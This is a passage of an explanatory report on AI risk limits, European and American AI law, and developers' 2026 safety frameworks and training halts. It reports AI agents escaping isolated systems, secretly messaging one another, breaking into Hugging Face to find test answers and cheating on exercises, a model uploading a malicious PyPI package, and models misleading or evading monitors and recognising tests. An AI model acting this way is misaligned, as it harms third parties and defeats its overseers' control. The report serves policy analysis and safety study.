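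Teams must also share one risk budget. If one team loses a monitor while another has switched off a filter for repairs, the developer has to calculate the risk with both missing, because the combined increase may be far greater than the sum of the separate increases.

### Safeguards that fail together

The reduction from six million runs to 2,400 trials depends on the two barriers failing independently. If a tenth of the actions that get past one barrier also get past the other for the same reason, about one action in 4,000 gets past both. The probability of disaster then rises to about 2 × 10^-5, forty times the limit for a run, although each barrier still passes its own test. Testing the barriers together would reveal the problem, but demonstrating the original joint miss rate with such a test would take 480,000 trials without a miss.

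Anthropic found a shared weakness of this kind when it investigated Mythos 5. During a hacking exercise with accidental internet access, the model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the incident because the reasoning led them to treat it as a simulation too.

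The monitor in the nine-hour example lowers the risk from 10^-3 to 10^-5, so it must catch 99 dangerous cases in 100. If the model's reasoning misled the monitor in one case out of three, the risk would be about 3 × 10^-4 per year even with all equipment working. That is more than thirty times the developer's deployment share.

Safeguards that rely less on the model's reasoning did better. Anthropic found that its newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably catch such behaviour, and that the hacking filters on a released model would have stopped all three incidents it studied in depth. However, Anthropic ran these checks on incidents it already knew about. Evaluators also commonly switch such filters off for hacking tests, and a developer can't count a disabled safeguard as a layer of protection.

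A monitor's miss rate measured on one model may not hold for the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security rules less often overall. Even so, a developer would have to measure the miss rate again for each new model.

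### Models that behave differently when tested

The rule of three works only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Models can sometimes tell the two apart. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Astra showed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade news site Forkast. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognised 41.1% of them, only the other 58.9% would provide evidence, and the developer would need about ten million clean runs rather than six million. If it recognised every test, no number of clean runs would be enough.

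Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better when the consequences are real. But Mythos 5 had said the same thing while on the real internet. When Anthropic edited its transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test because the model said it was a test.

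Two tests of the same model can even support opposite conclusions about its risk. According to a post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The first result would justify giving Astra a smaller share of the risk budget than Sol, and the second would justify giving it a larger one.

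If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the tests missed a dangerous tendency, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a tendency would cause a tier 2 accident, the correction for flawed arguments adds 10^-5 to the estimated risk. That alone is twenty times the limit for a training run. OpenAI warns in its own system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and for which tests are only one part of the safety case.

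Some problems appear only in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic gave an earlier model a 24-hour review before wider internal use, and that the most worrying behaviour emerged afterwards. It recommends staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Under the example's limits, a new model could start with a few users and a tenth of the deployment share, 10^-6 per year, and receive more only if precursors remained rare. But those first users would already face real risk, so the developer would have to estimate it and count it against the budget before it had any evidence from use.

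## What European and American law requires of AI developers

Neither the European Union nor any American state sets limits like those in the worked example on the probability of harm from frontier AI. European law comes closest, since it requires developers of the most capable models to set their own limit on acceptable risk and to stop if a model exceeds it. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Congress has passed nothing comparable, although its members and the developers made a series of proposals in late 2026.

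### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by signing the Code, which commits it to give the Commission's AI Office a written safety framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way.

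Under the Code's safety chapter, the developer first identifies the systemic risks of its model, which must include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It works out how each could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. It then compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has written and justified itself. These criteria normally consist of risk tiers, which must be measurable and describe what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level, so that the developer has a plan for the next advance.

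The criteria must also include a safety margin, to allow for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. For example, if a developer's threshold is a score of 60% on a hacking test, and its testers think they may be understating the model's ability by 10 points, the developer should act at 50%. Under the Code, the developer chooses the size of the margin.

If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it reduces the risk. This is stricter than the NRC's safety goals, which do not bind individual plants.

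The Code requires developers to estimate probability, but not to use numbers. An estimate can be a category such as "moderate" or a position in a risk matrix, and developers can define their risk tiers by capabilities alone. Two developers could therefore accept very different chances of the same disaster and both comply. The NRC's proposed rules for advanced reactors also let applicants suggest their own target, but the NRC would have to accept it before licensing the plant. The European Commission receives a report on each new AI model and can intervene if it finds the developer's reasoning inadequate, but it does not license models.

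The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, whereas the five companies convicted over Buncefield paid less than £10 million between them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

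The Commission would find it easier to punish a developer for skipping a step than for choosing a lax criterion. A company that released a model after its own staff judged the risk unacceptable would plainly have broken the Code. If the company had instead chosen a very permissive tier and justified it plausibly, the Commission would have to show that the justification was inadequate, and it would have no official figure to compare the tier with.

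### How the companies' policies measure up

Many developers had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, following the commitments they made in Seoul. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

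Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on analysing and evaluating risk. Copying one another would therefore help the companies much more with governance than with risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for risk analysis may still need to be developed.

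The scores cover what the documents commit a company to, which may differ from what its staff do. They also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues took as their ideal the framework by Campos and colleagues, which is built around a stated risk tolerance, so a company that deliberately chose capability thresholds over probability limits would lose marks. Campos and Papadatos worked on both papers.

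Other criticisms in the assessment don't depend on a preference for numbers. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change.

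OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to satisfy both the European Code and California's law. The framework shows how a developer can follow the Code without stating a probability limit. For most types of risk, it sorts models into three tiers. For cyberattacks, a tier 1 model offers little more than public sources or known methods. A tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

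OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, based on the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the risk is too high, it does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. Its framework doesn't include a maximum acceptable probability. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, so an outsider with the same test results could not be sure of reaching the same conclusion.

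The safety margin is more concrete. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. It also treats the ability a model shows in a single round of testing as a minimum, because better tools or prompts may reveal more. OpenAI records why it considers a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. If it follows this rule, its staff will know in advance what kind of news should make them reopen a decision.

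OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and gives no tiers for it, and most of the framework's tiers for loss of control are provisional. The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

OpenAI tightened its procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system. An auditor can verify that a training cluster has no internet connection far more easily than that the chance of escape is one in a million. The FAA likewise relies on particular design features when it can't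 determine a probability.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some policies assess marginal risk, the increase over the risk that already exists, including from rivals' models. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which excludes any model that adds nothing to what people can already get elsewhere.

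The argument for such clauses is that safeguards achieve little if criminals can use another company's model. The safeguards still inconvenience honest customers, such as security researchers whose questions resemble an attacker's. They can also make the careful company lose customers, and with them its influence over how the industry develops.

This argument works better for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 1% annual chance of a disaster caused by criminals. If the same criminals could use either model, a second unprotected model might raise the chance only to 1.1%. But if each model had an independent 1% chance of escaping control and causing a disaster by itself, two models would have a chance of

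1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

A competitor clause should not apply to the safeguards against escape, because a rival's dangerous model does not make one's own less likely to escape. Even in the criminal case, the increase of 0.1 percentage points is ten times the worked example's annual limit of 10^-4 for a tier 2 disaster across the whole industry, though it is small compared with the rival's 1%.

Small increases also add up. Suppose each new model is allowed to add 10^-5 to the annual risk from existing models. Ten releases that each add the full amount would together use up that same budget of 10^-4, and fifty would add five times the budget. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because the rival may have a similar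 clause.

OpenAI's other conditions depend on its own judgment that the landscape has changed and that overall risk will not rise much. It would make that judgment just after a competitor had launched a product without the burden of equivalent safeguards. A fixed cap on total risk would prevent the gradual increase, but one careless company could then reach the cap by itself and leave the careful ones unable to release anything. Someone would need the power to act against the careless company, and no developer can gain that power by changing its own policy.

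### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

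These figures describe how bad the harm must be, and the only condition on likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material". A risk that meets the definition doesn't oblige the developer to stop. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

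In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that he and his colleagues used these thresholds to define a major terrorist attack carried out with AI, because some frontier AI laws contain them.

A developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, because prosecutors could more easily test a promise to keep the annual chance of a catastrophe below one in a million than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. The NRC saw a similar problem with reactors and left the industry's target for core damage voluntary.

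New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislature dropped this ban when they agreed on the final text. Illinois has also enacted safeguards, which some of the federal proposals would partly override.

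California may go further. On 18 November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended allowing state officials to order an immediate emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The panel would also cut the normal deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours and require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

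The panel wants the state rather than the companies to write baseline safety standards. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help design their own successors. These are recommendations for legislation, and the standards would include a numeric limit only if the people who write them choose to set one.

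A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they audit. The panel therefore suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. It also suggests that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence.

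According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called technical kill switches redundant, while OpenAI backed "effective shutdown controls" and annual independent audits. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair. Jefferson Public Radio reports that the suit seeks to hold OpenAI legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If it succeeds, developers could have to pay for incidents far below the 50-casualty threshold.

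### The Anthropic draft and the test of imminent harm

Testing remains voluntary at the federal level. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the administration had not published the standards it uses to test frontier models, and that neither officials nor companies had to disclose the results.

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would impose duties much like California's and require regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have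 to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that even then, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and that the bill would prohibit any other federal agency from halting it independently. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Companies could pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment did not depend on the results, so the pressure described at the California hearing would remain.

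The draft would limit only harm that is imminent. A model with a 1% annual chance of killing thousands of people would exceed the worked example's limit for mass casualties by a factor of 10,000, but a judge could not easily call that harm imminent. Proof would also be hard to obtain. At Davis-Besse, the NRC wanted firm evidence of a leak before ordering a shutdown, but it could get that evidence only from a shutdown. Commerce could face the same problem if a court wanted firm evidence of an approaching catastrophe.

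Speed is also a problem. In the AISI tests, agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet for three days before anyone noticed, and staff then ended the runs within an hour. A procedure that allows 72 hours for a report and then requires a court hearing might work for a planned release, but it would be too slow for an agent already attacking other systems. In that case, the developer would have to stop the model.

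A high bar protects companies from arbitrary decisions. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, an abrupt shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 earlier in 2026 had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight, and the industry wanted to avoid another such chaotic episode. Requiring a court order would make officials explain their reasons to a judge. But Congress could keep that requirement without the test of imminence, and let the court suspend a model whose safeguards fell short of a published standard.

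### Hazard levels and speed limits

In November an unsigned policy document, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), proposed a common scale of AI hazard levels. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define the levels within six months, test them against real incidents, and set the safeguards for each. The scale would be based on how the Department of Energy classifies nuclear facilities and how health authorities classify laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Federal examiners with full access would work inside the leading AI companies and check whether the safeguards matched each model's hazard level.

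This scheme would regulate how dangerous a model could be, not how likely it is to cause harm. It resembles the FAA's rule for rockets, which calls for an abort system if a failure could hurt enough people, however unlikely that failure seems. Such a rule avoids estimating likelihood, the least reliable part of the calculation, and it gives every company the same scale, which the European Code doesn't. But two models at the same level could pose very different risks if, for example, one has far more users. The document also does not specify whether examiners could stop a training run or a release. Its explicit penalties concern military and intelligence uses, where companies could face civil liability for knowingly concealing serious risks.

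Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published broader proposals on 30 November. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent auditors with the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek summary of the essay, says the risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out the mandatory tests.

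The last of the five elements is a capability threshold with legal force. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. They could act long before harm was imminent, which the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated a few weeks earlier would not allow. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, whereas Amodei's essay treats federal law as a minimum that states may exceed.

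The speed limit would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod in a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. Even if training took no time, a company could produce at most four to six generations a year in which each model helped build the next. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26 a year.

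Unlike a limit on the risk per training run, a waiting period restricts how many generations a company can produce. It requires no probability estimates and gives testers time to find problems. But it does not limit how dangerous each generation may be, so it would have to accompany some other limit.

OpenAI replied within hours with its own proposal. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text.

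Developers can calculate perplexity continuously during training, with little computation. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that values from different laboratories are hard to compare, and that the measure does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more dangerous without crossing the limit. OpenAI also did not specify who would enforce the limits.

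### What Congress may do

Other proposals differ mainly in who decides. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models for their ability to assist cyberattacks or the use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and that release would generally depend on following its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, whereas in the worked example work stops if the regulator doesn't answer in time. The bill's rule protects companies from regulatory delays, but if the agency were understaffed, they could release models it hadn't finished reviewing.

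Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These tests could provide estimates to compare with a risk limit, but, as with aircraft software, no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate a very low failure rate.

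At the other extreme, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Casar argues that slowing development is not enough. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a pause or ban infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. A ban would remove the need to choose an acceptable probability, but officials would still need a capability test to decide which models are too powerful.

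Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that they might get some help from sceptical Republicans but will find it hard to pass AI legislation, because Congress works slowly and the technology changes fast. President Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the existing FRONTIER Act bill may return with audits of recursive self-improvement but without its earlier Republican co-author. The bill would override only less strict state laws.

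An example shows how these rules differ in practice. Suppose a developer's best estimate is that a new model has a 1% chance per year of helping someone kill more than 50 people, and nobody has evidence that anyone is preparing an attack. That chance is a hundred times the worked example's limit for the whole industry.

| Law or proposal | What it limits | Likely effect on this model |
|---|---|---|
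| European Code | Risk, by criteria the developer chooses | The developer must stop if its own criteria make the risk unacceptable. The Commission can demand safeguards or a withdrawal |
| California and New York laws | No level of risk | The developer must follow its published framework, which may or may not require it to stop |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent harm | Probably no suspension |
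| Graded hazard levels | Capability, matched to safeguards | The developer must have the safeguards for the model's level, whatever its estimate |
| Amodei's proposals | Capability, and the speed of self-improvement | The authorities could block the model if its safeguards lagged behind its capabilities |
| OpenAI's reply | Capability | The developer must show adequate safeguards at each limit, with enforcement undecided |

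A 1% figure would not settle any of these cases. Congress or the Commission could change that without writing a number into law. The American airworthiness rules require only that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable", and the FAA supplied the figure of one in a billion in separate guidance. A regulator could do the same for "acceptable" in the European Code or "foreseeable and material" in California. Cyberattacks would be the most practical risk to start with, since researchers can check risk estimates for them against recorded losses.

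## Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause and OpenAI's training halts

In 2026, American law left AI developers largely free to decide when a model was too dangerous to keep training. Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause in February. OpenAI halted some of its most important training in August and again in September, after its agents escaped the isolated systems where it ran them. Both companies publicly explained at least some of these decisions, which allows a comparison of what led them to stop and what they required before restarting.

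### Anthropic's pledge and what replaced it

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous their abilities were and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or hold back the release if its models became more capable than its safeguards allowed. Other developers had comparable rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development and deployment in all three policies it compared.

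The pledge depended on capability thresholds, and Anthropic attached no probability of harm to it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a forum post comparing companies' policies, quotes a requirement to explain how the developer had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals "to acceptable levels", but outsiders could not tell what those levels were.

In version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the safety levels with a requirement to make a strong argument that its models are safe. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the changes critically. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on both the total and marginal risk from its models. It also publishes a roadmap of planned safeguards, which it describes as public goals rather than commitments. Major advances in capability need approval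 from senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

Anthropic also removed dangerous cyber, radiological and nuclear abilities from the list that the policy covers. Mowshowitz guesses that it dropped cyber because its models would by now reach any threshold.

Anthropic's promise to hold back now applies only when it is ahead of its competitors. If competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic plans to match them, but if it fails to do so despite considerable effort, it will not delay its work for that reason.

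### Competition and measurement as reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. Whether this is right depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. Suppose Anthropic's work adds 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, but its example leads competitors to take more care and lowers their contribution from 2 points to 1.9. A pause would remove 0.2 points and add back 0.1, so it would reduce the total risk. If Anthropic's example lowered the competitors' contribution by 0.3 points instead, a pause would increase the total risk. Nobody has measured this influence, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to overestimate it.

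The other reason was that capabilities are hard to measure. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic doubted that it could tell accurately when a model had reached a capability that called for a pause, and could not say in advance where all the red lines would be. This difficulty is real, and it affects probability limits even more, because a developer that cannot measure what its model can do has little hope of estimating how likely the model is to cause a disaster.

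Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic set fixed levels to bind itself when its promise became hard to keep, or at least to make itself admit that it had broken the promise. He argues that a company that only has to convince itself can always write a convincing safety case if it wants to badly enough. Another critic he cites argues that if Anthropic cannot trust its own measurements, the experiment in self-governance has failed. Mowshowitz also worries that Anthropic may not be ready to pause in an emergency, because it no longer has to maintain the practical ability to do so.

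Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, believes the new version still serves the policy's original aims, which were to push the company to build safeguards, to try out practices that others could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. The Risk Reports may well help build that agreement. Anthropic must also update its analysis when it releases a new model, so the public doesn't have to wait up to six months for information about it.

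But the exception for a company that is behind removes much of the pledge's value. If five developers all adopted the same rule, at most one could be in the lead, and the other four could continue. If the race was too close to identify a leader, all five could continue, so the rule would give the least protection when competition was most intense.

### Anthropic's own halts

Anthropic did halt some work later in 2026. In August, after its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, it announced that it had stopped external cyber evaluations. It had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks. In RL, a model attempts tasks and the developer reinforces behaviour that scores well.

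At the end of November, Anthropic was delaying the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it made this decision independently of any security incidents.

If six weeks is a fixed period, Anthropic won't have to judge when it is safe to resume, and managers in a hurry will have no test to argue about. But the delay will also end whether or not the safeguards have improved.

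These halts show that a company can stop work without having promised to. They are weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if it fell behind. In September, Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that he thought it had a clear edge over its competitors, big enough to let it hold back its next large models.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face grew out of behaviour that first appeared in May, when OpenAI was training research models it did not plan to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many of the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some found ways round both restrictions and began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal server. An internal team noticed examples of both in late May.

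On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage on the server. Security staff rebuilt it and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The leaders handling the problem did not know that agents had been using the server to communicate, and by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test exercises. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day.

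The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already obtained the right answers by cheating, but believed that the test would also check how they had found them, which it did not. Of the exercises they discussed, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI could have identified that group from earlier results, although unsolved exercises are also the most informative about a new model.

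Almost eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access, on 26 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. As with the sticking gauge at Buncefield, some staff had seen a precursor, but the people who could have acted on it did not understand how serious it was. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

OpenAI also ran these tests without safeguards it already had. It did not use its monitors, which read a model's reasoning and actions, or the software and instructions that accompany its models in ChatGPT. When OpenAI later added the software and instructions, agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. In the worked example, losing a monitor raised the risk by about the same factor.

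OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The test favors the monitors because OpenAI had improved them using what it learned from this incident, and the next one may look different.

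### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI announced a series of halts between July and September, each covering different work.

| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Stated cost | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From July | The attack on Hugging Face | Frontier models running in research clusters with the ability to execute code or use internet tools | Work without those abilities, and other work as staff cleared it | "Great cost and delays" to research, with no figure | Staff find that each piece of work can safely resume |
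| Two weeks, announced 18 August | The attack, and signs that Astra might be dangerous at hacking | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Other research that met the new security rules | As above | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run, held until 28 August | As above | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | As above | More evidence of alignment |
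| 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training and testing of the most capable models | Tests in which agents tried to escape | A "real competitive cost", with no figure | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported in late September | Poor results in alignment tests | The model's release | Plans for further training from the same base model | None | None |

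The August halts had two causes. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that OpenAI had tested Astra, then its next model, and could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI describes this as the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

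OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for some of this. It requires a model that reaches a Critical threshold to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks, even during development. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient and can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains the halts announced on 18 August. OpenAI had not yet moved a significant number of Astra training runs and tests to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment research first. The company did not estimate the financial cost of the delay, but it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. This extra computing power is still needed after a halt ends. The news site PYMNTS highlighted the competition in its headline,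 *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

On 26 August OpenAI wrote that its largest run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Two days later it restarted the run. It may have had good reasons, but it had not specified in either August post how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not check whether it had met its condition.

### The September halt and its end

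On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was far faster than in July. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

The halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, but did not announce this until 23 October. During the halt, it had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. Despite the improvements OpenAI had made in August, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape from isolated systems and reach the internet. OpenAI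 fixed these problems before it resumed.

OpenAI added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is limited because the agents in July had succeeded by combining several flaws with considerable effort.

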